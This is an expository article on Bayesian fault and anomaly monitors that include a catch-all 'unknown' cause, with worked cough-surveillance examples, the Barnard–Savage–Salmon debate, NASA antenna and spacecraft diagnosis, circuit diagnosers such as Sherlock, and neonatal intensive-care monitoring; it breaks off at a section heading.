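# Catch-all components in Bayesian monitoring: detecting failures that no one has specified

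## How a monitor can allow for causes it has not modelled

A monitoring system watches a stream of data, such as a spacecraft's telemetry, a patient's heart rate or a hospital's daily admissions, and raises an alarm when something goes wrong. A Bayesian monitor has a list of possible causes, such as "all is normal", "the pump has failed" or "influenza is spreading". For each one, somebody has written a probability model of the data it would produce, and the monitor computes how probable each cause is given the observed data. The causes with their own models are the monitor's known causes, and anything else that could produce the data is an unmodelled cause. An unmodelled cause can be a virus new to humans or a pump fault that every engineer has heard of but nobody has built a model for.

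A monitor's list of possible causes is never complete, and in some fields completing it is impossible. In *Bayesian Modeling of Unknown Diseases for Biosurveillance*, Shen and Cooper (2009) note that the outbreak diseases that could appear but have not yet are too numerous and varied to model one by one, even if anyone could predict them well. They therefore add a single catch-all component to represent all unmodelled causes together.

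### Bayes' rule over a list of causes

Before the current data come in, each cause has a prior weight, the probability that the designer gives it from past experience. The model of the cause then supplies a likelihood, which is the probability of exactly these data if that cause is at work. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and divides by the total over the list:

$$P(\text{cause}_i \mid \text{data}) = \frac{P(\text{cause}_i)\,P(\text{data} \mid \text{cause}_i)}{\sum_j P(\text{cause}_j)\,P(\text{data} \mid \text{cause}_j)}$$

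The result is the posterior, the cause's probability given the data. Because of the division, the posteriors always add up to 1. This is a problem in a closed list, a model that assumes its known causes are the only possible ones, because the listed causes receive all the probability however badly they fit the data. A cause missing from the list in effect has a prior of zero, so its posterior is zero whatever its likelihood. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, connect this with Cromwell's rule, the statistician Dennis Lindley's advice to use priors of 0 and 1 only for logical falsehoods and logical truths.

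When something new happens, a monitor with a closed list of causes classifies it as either normal or the nearest known fault. *Conflict and Surprise* (Laskey, 2013) mentions a medical system that confidently misdiagnoses a patient whose disease is missing from its model, and a threat-assessment system that mistakes the "ghost targets" created by a jamming device for real ones.

In a small example simplified from Shen and Cooper's outbreak model, 20 patients come to an emergency department and 11 of them have a cough. On a normal day each patient has a 0.3 chance of having a cough; with the one disease that the monitor models, the chance is 0.8. If the cough rate is $r$, the probability of 11 coughs in 20 patients is $\binom{20}{11} r^{11}(1-r)^{9}$, which is 0.012 for the normal rate and 0.0074 for the disease rate. Neither rate fits well, because the observed rate of 55% is halfway between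 them.

Those two rates rest on past data or expert knowledge; priors of this concentrated kind are informative. For the catch-all nobody knows the cough rate, so the designer uses a diffuse distribution and treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The likelihood then has to be an average over all the rates, which statisticians call a marginal likelihood:

$$\int_0^1 \binom{20}{11} r^{11}(1-r)^{9}\,dr = \frac{1}{21} \approx 0.048$$

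Any other count from 0 to 20 would give the same 1/21.

| Cause | Prior weight | Likelihood | Weight × likelihood | Posterior | Posterior with no catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.90 | 0.012 | 0.0108 | 87.5% | 95% |
| Known disease | 0.08 | 0.0074 | 0.0006 | 4.8% | 5% |
| Catch-all | 0.02 | 0.048 | 0.00095 | 7.7% | – |

The catch-all explains the data best, with a marginal likelihood four times that of the normal model (a Bayes factor of four) and more than six times that of the known disease. Its posterior probability is still only about 8%, because the normal model's prior was 45 times larger. Without the catch-all, the monitor reports "normal" at 95%, and nothing in its output shows that both of its models fit badly. An 8% chance of an unlisted cause is at least something a doctor can act on, for example by swabbing a few of the patients.

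More data sharpen the contrast. If a second group of 20 also contains 11 coughers, and both groups share the same unknown rate, the probability of the catch-all rises to about 48%. A third such group raises it to 92%. With the same 60 patients, the closed list's probability of "normal" rises from 95% to 97% and then 98%, because neither rate fits well but the normal rate fits slightly better than the disease rate, and this advantage accumulates with each group. If the first group had contained 13 coughers, the closed list would instead have assigned 83% to the known disease.

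The flat distribution also puts probability on counts that the new illness would rarely produce, such as 2 or 19. A model that used the illness's true rate, 0.55, would have put almost no probability on those counts, and so would have given 11 coughs a probability of 0.18 instead of 0.048.

### Extra classes, leaks and predictive checks

The catch-all in the example is an extra class with a diffuse distribution. Like the known causes, it has a posterior probability, so the monitor can report the probability of an unlisted cause. The designer has to supply its prior weight and its distribution, usually with little data on either. The distribution need not be entirely flat. Shen (2009), in *Bayesian Modeling of Anomalies Due to Known and Unknown Causes*, adds "semi-informative" priors for partly known diseases, such as one that resembles influenza.

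The builders of MUNIN, a network for diagnosing muscle and nerve disorders, added catch-alls one variable at a time, using "other" states and "other" variables. *Analysis in HUGIN of Data Conflict* (Jensen, Chamberlain and colleagues, 1990) describes the difficulties. Nobody could say what probabilities an "other" state should give to the findings, so the builders fed the network conflicting data and adjusted the probability tables until "other" responded as it should. Each "other" state also covered only one part of the network, so it could miss findings that were unremarkable individually but strange in combination. Combining the local states into a global one would have made the network drastically larger.

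A leak probability is a more limited way to allow for unlisted causes, used in Bayesian networks. These are diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects, and each effect has a table of probabilities for every combination of its causes. With $n$ yes-or-no causes, the table covers $2^n$ combinations. The "noisy-OR" rule needs only $n$ numbers because it assumes that each cause present has its own independent chance $p_i$ of producing the effect, which then occurs with probability $1 - \prod(1-p_i)$. Under this formula the effect cannot occur when all the listed causes are absent, so the list is treated as complete. Henrion (2013), in *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network*, therefore adds a base rate $p_0$, the leak, for "all other causes". In his network for root disorders of apple trees, a tree grows too late in the season with probability 0.1 when no listed cause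 is present, 0.6 after a warm autumn alone and 0.8 after late pruning alone. The last two figures already include the leak, so the formula must count it only once. For both causes together, it gives $1 - 0.9 \times \frac{0.4}{0.9} \times \frac{0.2}{0.9} = 0.91$. The plant pathologist Henrion consulted had estimated 0.9.

Leaks are common in diagnostic networks. Henrion, Provan and colleagues (2013), in *An Experimental Comparison of Numerical and Qualitative Probabilistic Reasoning*, used a network to diagnose a car that will not start. It has nine named faults and three leaks, one each for the engine's starting, its turning over and the charging system. *Knowledge Engineering for Large Belief Networks* (2013) treats the leak as one more cause that is always "on". Drawing each leak as a separate node would have almost doubled the size of that paper's network, so its builders folded the leaks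 into the probability tables. *Learning noisy-OR Bayesian Networks with Max-Product Belief Propagation* (2023) still connects a leak node to every other node.

The leak is a weak detector of new failures because each effect ordinarily has its own leak. If one unmodelled fault produces three symptoms at once, the network represents them as three independent leaks. With leak probabilities of 0.01, the chance of all three occurring together is one in a million, so some known cause will usually have a higher posterior probability even if it fits the symptoms badly.

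A predictive check needs no model of the alternative. The analyst picks a statistic, here the number of coughs, and calculates how often a known cause would produce a value at least as extreme as the one observed. At the normal rate, 11 or more coughs in 20 occur 1.7% of the time; in the known disease, 11 or fewer occur 1.0% of the time. Both models fail at the customary 5% level, so the check raises an alarm on the same data that left the catch-all at 8%. The check does not account for how rare new diseases are, and about one normal group in 58 would have at least this many coughs by chance. It also covers only what the analyst chose to measure, so it would miss an illness that left the number of coughs unchanged but struck only people from one street. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) points out that a high p-value shows only that one aspect of the data is unsurprising,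 and *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* (2022) also leaves the choice of aspect to the analyst.

For networks with many findings, Jensen and colleagues proposed a check that is cheap to compute. Findings that spring from one coherent case should be more probable together than they would be if they were independent, so the authors define a conflict measure:

$$\text{conf}(x,\dots,y) = \log_2 \frac{P(x)\cdots P(y)}{P(x,\dots,y)}$$

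Positive values of the conflict measure suggest a conflict. In their example, Mr Holmes learns that his burglar alarm has gone off while the seismometer in his house shows no vibration, although a burglar or an earthquake should have moved it. The ordinary calculation returns probabilities for burglary and earthquake without any warning. The conflict measure is 4.5, so the two findings are about 23 times less probable together than if they were independent.

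The measure soon revealed a real mistake. Jensen and colleagues asked MUNIN's model builder for a complete set of normal findings, entered them, and got a conflict of 23.3, which they could trace to one region of the network. The builder then saw that he had given them a value of 200 microvolts that should have been 540. Correcting it reduced the conflict to −1.5. The measure cannot by itself distinguish flawed data or a gap in the model from a rare case that the model covers. To do that, Jensen and colleagues look for a listed cause whose probability rises by a larger factor than the conflict. In the Holmes example, a flood, with a prior of one in a thousand, passes this test.

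Laskey shows that such checks are closer to a catch-all than they look. She writes the full truth as a mixture, $P = (1-\varepsilon)P^a + \varepsilon P^o$, where $P^a$ is the model in use, $P^o$ is whatever holds when its assumptions fail, and $\varepsilon$ is small. After the data arrive, the odds that the assumptions have failed are

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\times\frac{P^o(\text{data})}{P^a(\text{data})}$$

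In the cough example, that is 1/49 times about 4, which again gives 8%. But nobody has $P^o$, since anyone who did would already have repaired the model. Laskey instead uses a "straw model", a crude alternative that nobody believes and that is used only to reveal a bad fit. The conflict measure uses a straw model in which all findings are independent.

A straw model that the designer fixes in advance gives some protection against false alarms. If the model in use is correct, the ratio of the straw model's likelihood to that of the model in use averages at most 1, so it has at most a 1% chance of reaching 100 or more. *On the Detection of Conflicts in Diagnostic Bayesian Networks Using Abstraction* (2013) relies on Laskey's theorem to this effect when it recommends warning the user at high values. Small values are much weaker evidence that the model is wrong, since Laskey constructs a case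 in which the conflict measure is positive 55% of the time although the model is correct.

### "Something else" in the philosophy of science

The objection that nobody has $P^o$ is older than any of these systems. In a discussion published in 1962, which the Error Statistics blog reprinted as *G.A. Barnard* (2017), the statistician George Barnard argued that probabilities add up to 1 only over a complete list of hypotheses, and that nobody has such a list. The Bayesian statistician Leonard Savage replied that one can complete the list with a catch-all "something else". He admitted that the probability of any particular datum given "something else" would be vague, but thought the approach would work as long as one honestly believed "something else" was rather improbable. Barnard answered that we do not know the probability that a penny comes up heads given "something else", and that a hypothesis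 that gives no probabilities for data is useless in the calculation.

Lindley saw no difficulty. He argued that a posterior is conditional on nothing new turning up, and that one sets aside a small probability ε for anything not listed. Barnard replied that ε could be anything up to 1, and that posteriors based on different lists of hypotheses are not comparable.

Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science*, credits Abner Shimony with the term "catch-all hypothesis", which entered the philosophy of science through Shimony's 1970 essay *Scientific Inference*. Shimony wanted inquiry to be open-minded, so his "tempering condition" requires every seriously proposed hypothesis to have a prior high enough to give it a chance of being accepted once the investigation is over. In *Vindication*, he traces this condition back to Harold Jeffreys. According to Salmon, Shimony also wanted the catch-all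 to have a fairly high prior because science is difficult and frustrating. Wenmackers and Romeijn add that he would not put a number on this prior.

Savage's "very small" starting weight for the catch-all and Shimony's "fairly high" one lead to different alarms. If the catch-all in the cough example starts at 0.3 instead of 0.02, and the other two weights shrink in proportion, the same 11 coughs bring it to 64%.

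Wesley Salmon thought the catch-all's likelihood was a worse problem than its prior. The catch-all is the disjunction of every hypothesis that nobody has yet conceived. Some of these hypotheses would make the evidence certain, but we cannot infer from that how probable the evidence is under the whole disjunction. Salmon (1990) writes in *The Appraisal of Theories* that working this out would require predicting the future course of science. He therefore compares only theories that someone has stated. Dividing one theory's posterior by another's cancels the denominator of Bayes' rule, which contains the catch-all's term.

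That may satisfy a scientist choosing between two theories, but it does not help a monitor. In the cough example, "normal" is 18 times as probable as the known disease with or without a catch-all, and the ratio does not show that both models fit badly. Salmon himself gives the example of David Brewster, who in the nineteenth century found dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight that had passed through certain gases. Neither the wave theory nor the particle theory of light could explain the lines, and Salmon remarks that, with hindsight, the catch-all was looking very strong.

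In 1992, John Earman considered what happens when somebody thinks of a new theory. Scientists "shave off" some of the catch-all's probability and give it to the new theory, leaving the probabilities of the older theories unchanged. This dissatisfied him because later theories would receive ever smaller shares. Wenmackers and Romeijn developed the idea into what they call open-minded Bayesianism, and their running example shows a closed list of hypotheses failing. A food inspector assumes that 1% of dishes carry salmonella in a careful kitchen and 20% in a careless one. She tests five dishes and all are positive. The likelihood of this result is $10^{-10}$ for a careful kitchen and $3.2 \times 10^{-4}$ for a careless one. Starting from equal priors, she must conclude that the kitchen is more than three million times as likely to be careless as careful, even though five positives would be very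 improbable in a careless kitchen too. Then it occurs to her that the test strips may be contaminated, which would make five positives certain.

In the "vocal" version of their scheme, the catch-all has an undetermined prior and likelihood, which appear in the formulas as symbols. The posteriors of the explicit hypotheses therefore have no numerical values, and only the ratios between them can be calculated. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (2021) points out that the scheme also loses the classical guarantee that the probabilities will converge on the true hypothesis, and offers a modified version that keeps a form of the guarantee.

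A monitor that must report a probability needs a value for every term in its formulas. Its designer is better placed than Salmon's scientist, however, because the data arrive in a fixed format. Among twenty patients, the number with a cough can take only 21 values, and it is easy to spread probability over them. Under a flat catch-all, the answer to Barnard's question about the penny is one half. That answer is stipulated without any knowledge of what the unlisted causes are like, so Barnard's objection still holds logically. In practice, designers can test whether a particular stipulation leads to alarms when there is a new failure and to few alarms otherwise.

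### Measuring how well a monitor detects failures

A monitor raises an alarm when its posterior, Bayes factor or p-value crosses a threshold. The false-alarm rate is how often it does this when nothing is wrong. Some researchers give this rate as a share of normal cases and others as a number per unit of time. Shen and Cooper count false alarms per month, and note that people in disease surveillance often cite one a month as the tolerable maximum. Detection delay is the time from the start of a failure to the first alarm.

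Lowering the alarm threshold shortens the delay in detection but adds false alarms. Suppose an emergency department sees 20 patients a day and raises an alarm when 11 or more of them cough. If each patient normally has a 30% chance of coughing, a false alarm occurs about once in 58 days. If an illness raises that chance to 55%, the probability of an alarm each day is 59%. Lowering the threshold to 10 coughs raises this probability to 75%, but false alarms then occur about once in 21 days.

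AUC ("area under the curve") measures a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen abnormal case above a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Counting coughs has an AUC of about 0.95 for this illness. AUC is convenient for comparing detectors, but it doesn't measure delay, and it gives weight to thresholds so low that no hospital would tolerate the number of alarms. Where delay matters, it is fairer to set every monitor to the same false-alarm rate and measure how long each takes to raise an alarm, as Shen and Cooper did.

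## NASA's ground antennas and spacecraft: an extra "unknown" state

Between 1991 and 1994, Padhraic Smyth of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory developed a fault monitor with a flat catch-all much like the one in the cough example, and tried it on a working antenna in NASA's Deep Space Network. The network's three ground stations, in California, Spain and Australia, communicate with spacecraft throughout the solar system. Signals from such distances are faint (each Voyager probe transmits with 20 watts), so a dish that points slightly off its target can lose data permanently. Smyth and Mellstrom's *Fault Diagnosis of Antenna Pointing Systems using Hybrid Neural Network and Signal Processing Models* reports that when a dish stopped pointing properly, operators often shut it down to protect the structure, switched communication with the spacecraft to another antenna if they could, and looked for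 the cause afterwards, when the original conditions were hard to reproduce.

Two 7.5-horsepower motors raise and lower the dish. Tachometers measure the motors' speed, an encoder measures the dish's angle, and a controller compares the readings with its commands and corrects the motors. Smyth explains in *Hidden markov models for fault detection in dynamic systems*, his patent on the monitor, that a faulty part in such a feedback loop shows up only indirectly. No one could list all the faults, either. Smyth writes in *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems* that a large antenna has thousands of possible fault conditions. Each is very unlikely, but there is a significant chance that at least one will occur over some period.

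### Hidden Markov models

The monitor samples motor current, tachometer voltages and other signals 50 times a second, and divides the record into four-second windows of 200 samples. It reduces each window to a few numbers, called features, such as the variance of a signal. A classifier then uses the features to calculate a probability for each state of the antenna, either normal or one of the known faults.

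Judging every window separately wastes information. An antenna that was normal four seconds ago is almost certainly normal now, and one with a broken tachometer still has a broken tachometer. A hidden Markov model makes use of this. It represents the antenna as moving between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on the state it is in. The states are "hidden" because the monitor observes only the features. If $\omega_i$ is a state, $\theta_t$ the features of window $t$, and $a_{ji}$ the probability of moving from state $j$ to state $i$ between one window and the next, then the weight of state $i$ is

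$$\alpha_i(t) = p(\theta_t \mid \omega_i)\sum_j a_{ji}\,\alpha_j(t-1)$$

Dividing each weight by the total gives the posterior. This is Bayes' rule again, except that the prior weights come from the previous window.

Smyth calculated the transition probabilities from reliability figures. If a fault occurs on average once an hour, or once every 900 windows, its chance of starting in any one window is 1/900. If a window's features are then 100 times as probable under the fault as under normal operation, the fault's posterior probability rises only to 10%. A second such window raises it to 92%, while a second window whose features are 100 times as probable under normal operation lowers it to 0.1%.

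In November 1991 Smyth and Mellstrom tested a neural network at the Goldstone station in the Mojave Desert on three faults they had trained it to recognise. On its own, the network misclassified five of 596 windows (0.84%) in about an hour, and all five were false alarms. Adding the hidden Markov model eliminated the errors, but its smoothing also tends to suppress anything brief, whether noise or a real fault lasting a few seconds, unless the model contains a state with a short expected duration.

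### Discriminative and generative models

The network in that test is a discriminative model, which learns the boundaries between the known states and estimates the posterior $p(\omega_i \mid \theta)$ directly. Its outputs add up to 1 over those states, so the states form a closed list. A generative model instead estimates how the features are distributed within each state, $p(\theta \mid \omega_i)$, and obtains the posterior through Bayes' rule. Discriminative models usually need less data because they can ignore features that don't help separate the states. But a window unlike anything in the training data still falls on one side or the other of each boundary. Networks like Smyth and Mellstrom's also tend to respond strongly to at least one class when the features go far beyond their usual range.

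Smyth and Mellstrom trained both kinds of model on three of the four states, then gave them data from the fourth, a fault. The network rated the fault data as normal, even more strongly than it had rated the normal data in its training set, so an operator would have seen nothing wrong. The generative model, which used a mixture of five bell curves for each state, also picked "normal" as the best of its three options. However, the likelihood was far below the usual level for normal data, and a drop like that can trigger an alarm. They wrote that deciding how large a drop should count was a matter of calibration. At this stage, their method used a predictive check but had no catch-all component.

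### A flat density with physical bounds

Smyth and Mellstrom (1993) introduced the catch-all state in *Failure Monitoring in Dynamic Systems*. They wanted a monitor for the network's 70-metre antennas, where engineers could not realistically switch faulty parts in and out to collect training data. They could train their new model on normal data alone, with one extra state to cover everything else.

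They gave the extra state a flat density over all the values that the features could take, and looked for physical or mathematical limits on those values. They used three features of the motor current. Two are the coefficients $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ in a formula that predicts each reading from the two before it:

$$x_t = \phi_1 x_{t-1} + \phi_2 x_{t-2} + \text{noise}$$

For the signal to keep a stable average and variance, the two coefficients must lie inside a triangle of area 4, so the flat density over the triangle is 1/4. The third feature is the standard deviation of the motor-current signal. It is about 20 millivolts in normal operation, and no fault was expected, from experience, to raise it above 1 volt. The flat density from 0 to 1 volt is 1 per volt. Multiplying the two densities gives 0.25 per volt, which is the likelihood of every possible window under the unknown state. If the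 estimated coefficients fell outside the triangle, the model set the probability of "normal" to zero.

Smyth and Mellstrom point out that the designer can trade missed faults against false alarms by moving the bounds. One option for designers who cannot find bounds is to give the extra state the normal state's distribution with a larger variance, as researchers have done in intensive care.

Smyth and Mellstrom tested the model on data from two days at a 34-metre antenna, with about half an hour in all for each test sequence. The data included three faults that engineers had introduced on purpose and one real fault, an encoder that failed intermittently. The model had training data only for the normal state and one fault, a short circuit in an amplifier, so the other three faults were unmodelled causes. They trained the model on one day's data and tested it on the other's, then swapped the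 days. In their plots, the model identifies all three unmodelled faults as "unknown", though its response is not perfect.

The model also raised at least two short alarms during a period that the experimenters had recorded as normal. After rechecking the sensor data, they concluded that the model had probably detected a real disturbance that nobody had noticed at the time. They may well be right, but people who recheck noisy data because of an alarm often find something odd in it. It would have been fairer to check some periods without alarms as well. The article gives no error rates.

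### The hybrid model and the Goldstone test

A purely generative model is worse at telling the known faults apart. Smyth therefore combined the two kinds, following a suggestion from the researcher R. P. Lippmann. In Smyth's hybrid, a density model estimates how probable the features are under the known states taken together. The flat density does the same for the unknown state, which is number $m+1$ after the $m$ known ones. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the antenna is in the unknown state:

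$$p(\omega_{m+1}\mid\theta)=\frac{p(\theta\mid\omega_{m+1})\,p(\omega_{m+1})}{p(\theta\mid\omega_{m+1})\,p(\omega_{m+1})+p(\theta\mid\omega_{\{1,\dots,m\}})\sum_{i=1}^{m}p(\omega_i)}$$

In words, this is the unknown state's prior weight times its likelihood, divided by the same product plus the corresponding product for all the known states. The neural network then divides the remaining probability among the known states:

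$$p(\omega_i\mid\theta)=p_d(\omega_i\mid\theta,\omega_{\{1,\dots,m\}})\,\bigl[1-p(\omega_{m+1}\mid\theta)\bigr]$$

Here $p_d$ is the network's output, which is correct only if one of the known states holds. If the unknown state has a probability of 70% and the network's output for a tachometer failure is 90%, the final probability of that failure is 27%.

Smyth tested the hybrid on a 34-metre antenna at Goldstone, with software running on a Macintosh II at the site. The network used 12 features from each four-second window and was trained to recognise the normal state and three common faults: a failed tachometer, a noisy tachometer and the amplifier's short circuit. Density models need much more data as the number of features grows, so the density model used only the two of these features that seemed most sensitive to changes in the system.

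The hidden Markov model had five states. Smyth assumed that each known fault occurred once an hour and lasted an hour, and that unknown faults occurred every 20 minutes and lasted 10 seconds. He made the unknown faults short because he believed that many of them were brief transients. A state that lasts $d$ windows on average has a probability of $1-1/d$ of continuing into the next window, which for 10 seconds is 0.6. He generally advised treating an unknown failure as at least as likely as any known one. In this test, an unknown fault was three times as likely to begin as each known fault, but would take up much less time overall.

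Smyth introduced a tachometer fault 15 minutes into the hour-long test and the short circuit at 45 minutes, each lasting 15 minutes. Between the eighth and tenth minutes, when the antenna was supposedly normal, the hybrid assigned some of the data to the unknown state. The original sensor record contained large transients of unknown origin in that interval. Versions of the monitor without the density model also detected something abnormal, but classified it as one of the known faults. The catch-all therefore corrected the diagnosis rather than catching a problem the other versions had missed, which would still keep an operator from looking for a fault that did not exist.

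The published plots compare the hybrid with a neural network without a hidden Markov model. The hybrid is much steadier, but Smyth attributes this to the smoothing, not the extra state. A generative model alone detected unknown states about as well as the hybrid but was significantly worse at separating the known ones. The hybrid's estimates also arrived at least 20 seconds late, because each one used the five windows that followed, and a typical unknown transient would be over by then.

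Smyth also left some known faults out of the network's training, then tested the monitor on them. He writes that it classified them as unknown "in all cases", but he does not report the number of cases, the detection time or the number of false alarms. Known faults may also be easier to detect than ones nobody foresaw. The density model used only two of the twelve features, so it would miss a new fault that affected only the other ten, and the network would classify that fault as a known one.

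*Markov monitoring with unknown states* (Smyth, 1994) gives a fuller account, again using data from one of the network's antennas, and concludes that the method is practical and effective. By then engineers were building the monitor into the software for new antennas, with the first delivery due in late 1994. They also planned to have it trigger a data logger, which would record unusual episodes so that someone could work out their causes later. The 20-second wait matters little for that purpose.

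### Choosing a density or choosing a threshold

Smyth admits that choosing a density for data of unknown origin is "basically ill-posed", and calls the need for one the main weakness of his method. Barnard made the same objection to the catch-all. The alternative is a predictive check that raises an alarm whenever the density under the known states falls below a threshold. Smyth considers choosing that threshold no easier than choosing the prior density, which he regards as a way to calculate the threshold.

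Rearranging his formula shows how. The unknown state becomes more probable than all the known ones together when

$$p(\theta\mid\omega_{\{1,\dots,m\}}) < p(\theta\mid\omega_{m+1})\times\frac{p(\omega_{m+1})}{\sum_{i=1}^{m}p(\omega_i)}$$

Suppose the only feature is the standard deviation of the motor-current signal, and that under the known states it follows a bell curve around 20 millivolts with a spread of 5 millivolts. The flat density is 1 per volt. If the unknown state has a prior weight of 1%, the right-hand side is about 0.01 per volt, and the standard deviation has to exceed about 41 millivolts before "unknown" is more probable.

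An engineer can judge whether a fault could push that standard deviation past one volt, or how often something unexpected happens to an antenna, more easily than whether 0.01 per volt is the right density for an alarm. Smyth and Mellstrom make a similar case in their 1993 article. They concede that the choice can never be purely objective, but they think a model should include reasonable prior information if it exists. Where no bounds exist, they would rather look for outliers than invent a prior. None of this guarantees a tolerable number of false alarms. To control that number, they suggest choosing the density with decision theory, which weighs the consequences of the different errors.

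### Unknown modes in circuit diagnosis

According to the same article, all earlier fault-monitoring methods its authors knew of assumed a complete list of states. In the related field of circuit diagnosis, a program with an explicit unknown state had existed since 1989.

Its predecessor was the General Diagnostic Engine, or GDE, described in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987). GDE has a circuit diagram and a model of how each component behaves when it works. It has no fault models, so it counts a component as faulty if the component's correct behaviour would contradict the readings. In one of the paper's examples, a circuit of three multipliers and two adders should output 12 and 12 but outputs 10 and 12. If each component starts with a 1% chance of being faulty, GDE gives one adder and one multiplier a 48% chance each. It then recommends measuring the connection between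 them, and a correct value there raises the adder's chance of being faulty to 94%.

To apply Bayes' rule, GDE needs the probability of a reading under each diagnosis. This is 1 if the diagnosis predicts the reading and 0 if it rules the reading out. If the diagnosis predicts nothing, each of the $m$ possible readings gets a probability of $1/m$, which is the same flat catch-all applied to a finite set of values. The two authors call this estimate "suspect", but expect it to do little harm because diagnoses that predict nothing tend to be improbable. The lecture slides *Statistically Optimal Configuration Management* credit the rule to them and give the 1 and the 0, but put a question mark for the remaining case.

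Without fault models, GDE rates absurd failures as being as likely as ordinary ones. For example, it rates a light bulb as equally likely to burn out or to stay lit permanently, even when disconnected. To fix this, de Kleer and Williams extended GDE into Sherlock in *Diagnosis with Behavioral Modes*. Sherlock gives each component a good mode, some known fault modes, and an unknown mode, which makes no predictions and so can never conflict with the evidence.

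Their example is a chain of three inverters, A, B and C, each of which turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. Each inverter works with probability 0.99. The most likely fault, with probability 0.008, is an output stuck at 1 for A and B and stuck at 0 for C. The opposite fault and the unknown mode each have probability 0.001. In the first test, the input is 0 and the output is 0, when it should be 1. In the second, the input is 1 and the output is 0, which is correct.

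| Diagnosis | Prior of the faulty mode | After the first test | After the second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| C stuck at 0 | 0.008 | 43% | 45% |
| B stuck at 1 | 0.008 | 43% | 45% |
| A stuck at 0 | 0.001 | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| A, B or C in its unknown mode | 0.001 each | 8.1% in total | 4.2% in total |

The stuck faults predict both outputs, whereas the unknown mode gives each output a probability of only one half, so each reading that a named fault explains makes the unknown mode less probable by comparison. If the second output had been 1 instead, no combination of named faults would fit, because a stuck inverter's output does not change with its input. Only diagnoses with an unknown mode would remain, with about a third of the probability for each inverter. According to de Kleer and Williams, earlier programs responded to an unforeseen fault by suggesting useless measurements or giving up.

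Smyth's unknown state covers the whole antenna, so it doesn't show where the fault is. Sherlock gives each component its own unknown mode, so a few more measurements can show which component to replace even if nobody understands how it failed. But giving every component several modes produces a huge number of combinations. Three inverters with four modes each have 64 possible diagnoses, compared with 8 in GDE, and de Kleer and Williams also ran Sherlock on circuits of 400 gates. To limit the computation, Sherlock concentrates on about five leading diagnoses and ignores any that are less than a hundredth as probable as the best one. It may therefore ignore an unknown mode with a small prior until measurements have eliminated the named faults. De Kleer and Williams mention that another researcher, Peter Struss, argued against including an unknown mode at all. They work through the inverter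 example in detail but don't report how often the unknown mode identified an unforeseen fault in the larger circuits.

### Livingstone on Deep Space One

Williams then worked on Livingstone, a program that applies model-based diagnosis to a whole machine such as a spacecraft (Williams 1996, *A Model-based Approach to Reactive Self-Configuring Systems*). Livingstone tracks the commands sent to each component and compares the sensor readings with its model's predictions. When they conflict, it searches for the most probable failures that would explain the readings.

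In May 1999 Livingstone flew on NASA's Deep Space One probe as part of an experiment called Remote Agent. McHale describes the failures that engineers simulated. When an electronics unit failed, the software reactivated it. When a sensor failed, the software correctly identified the sensor as faulty, rather than the device it was measuring. The last simulated failure was a stuck thruster. Engineers had thought of all these failures in advance, so the flight tested diagnosis and recovery only for foreseen faults and provides no evidence that an unknown mode can catch an unforeseen fault in space.

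Later missions did not supply that evidence either. *Intrinsic Hurdles in Applying Automated Diagnosis and Recovery to Spacecraft* was written by people who helped fly Livingstone on Deep Space One and its successor on the Earth Observer 1 satellite. It reports that no spacecraft project adopted the technology in operations. Schwabacher, Oza and Matthews point out that building such models takes a lot of labour and that it may be impossible to model every failure. They propose supplementing the models with methods that learn from data.

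### Adding a state once the monitor has found a new fault

A catch-all that works well collects data on unmodelled faults, and the designer can use these data to model them. Smyth's long-term aim was a program that would do this automatically by sorting the windows in the unknown state into distinct groups and adding each group to the hidden Markov model as a new state. He thought this might be impossible with continuous measurements without strong assumptions about the data.

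In *Online Degradation Assessment and Adaptive Fault Detection Using Modified Hidden Markov Model* (2010), Lee, Li and Ni assume that the readings in each state follow a bell curve. They first show how an ordinary hidden Markov model fails. In one simulation, a system with four known states moves to a fifth whose readings lie between those of the others. The posterior probabilities fluctuate visibly, which might serve as a warning. In another simulation, the fifth state's readings lie far from those of all the known states, and the model settles on the first state with a probability of 0.9972. Its transition probabilities allow only the first or the fourth state at that point. The fourth state's average is closer to the new readings, but readings in the first state vary twice as widely. The new readings are therefore hundreds of times more probable under the first state, though extremely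 improbable under both.

Lee and colleagues therefore add a predictive check. For each batch of readings, their monitor measures how far the batch's average is from the average of the state it has just inferred, scaled by the usual variation. If the distance exceeds a limit several times in a row, the monitor creates a new state and estimates its average and spread from the data. Unlike Smyth's method, this needs neither a flat density nor a prior weight for the unknown. Instead, the designer has to choose the limit and the number of repetitions. More repetitions mean fewer false alarms but slower detection.

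They tried the method on a lathe cutting a hard nickel alloy, where the known states were three degrees of tool wear and the monitor measured two forces on the tool. After the tool reached the third degree of wear, they shut off the coolant. The distance crossed the limit around the time of the shut-off, and the monitor added a state for the new condition. It classified 99.1% of the samples correctly, compared with 77.7% for the ordinary hidden Markov model, which had no state for cutting without coolant and so could not classify any of that period correctly. Lee and colleagues left the rate of false detections and the average detection delay to future work.

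## Premature babies in intensive care: a factor for unexplained change

A catch-all component need not be flat like Smyth's unknown state. In the 2000s, researchers in Edinburgh built one for premature babies by taking their model of a stable baby's record and widening it. Quinn, Williams and McIntosh, in *Factorial Switching Linear Dynamical Systems applied to Physiological Condition Monitoring*, call it the "X-factor". (This is Christopher Williams, not the Williams who worked on Livingstone.)

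Babies born three or four months early spend their first weeks in an incubator, where probes record their heart rate, blood pressure, temperature and blood oxygen every second. An ordinary monitor sounds an alarm when one of these readings crosses a fixed limit. If an electrode comes loose, the heart rate reads zero and the alarm sounds as though the heart had stopped. *Bayesian Condition Monitoring in Neonatal Intensive Care* (Quinn, 2008) cites two studies of children's intensive care units in which 94% and 86% of alarms were false.

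The Edinburgh monitor has models for a few common events, which its designers call factors. These include bradycardia (a temporary slowing of the heart), staff taking a blood sample, a temperature probe coming off, and staff opening the incubator to handle the baby. Many other things disturb the readings, including infections, neurological problems, drugs, a change of linen and the flash of a camera. Quinn and his colleagues thought it impractical to model them all.

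### Switching linear dynamical systems

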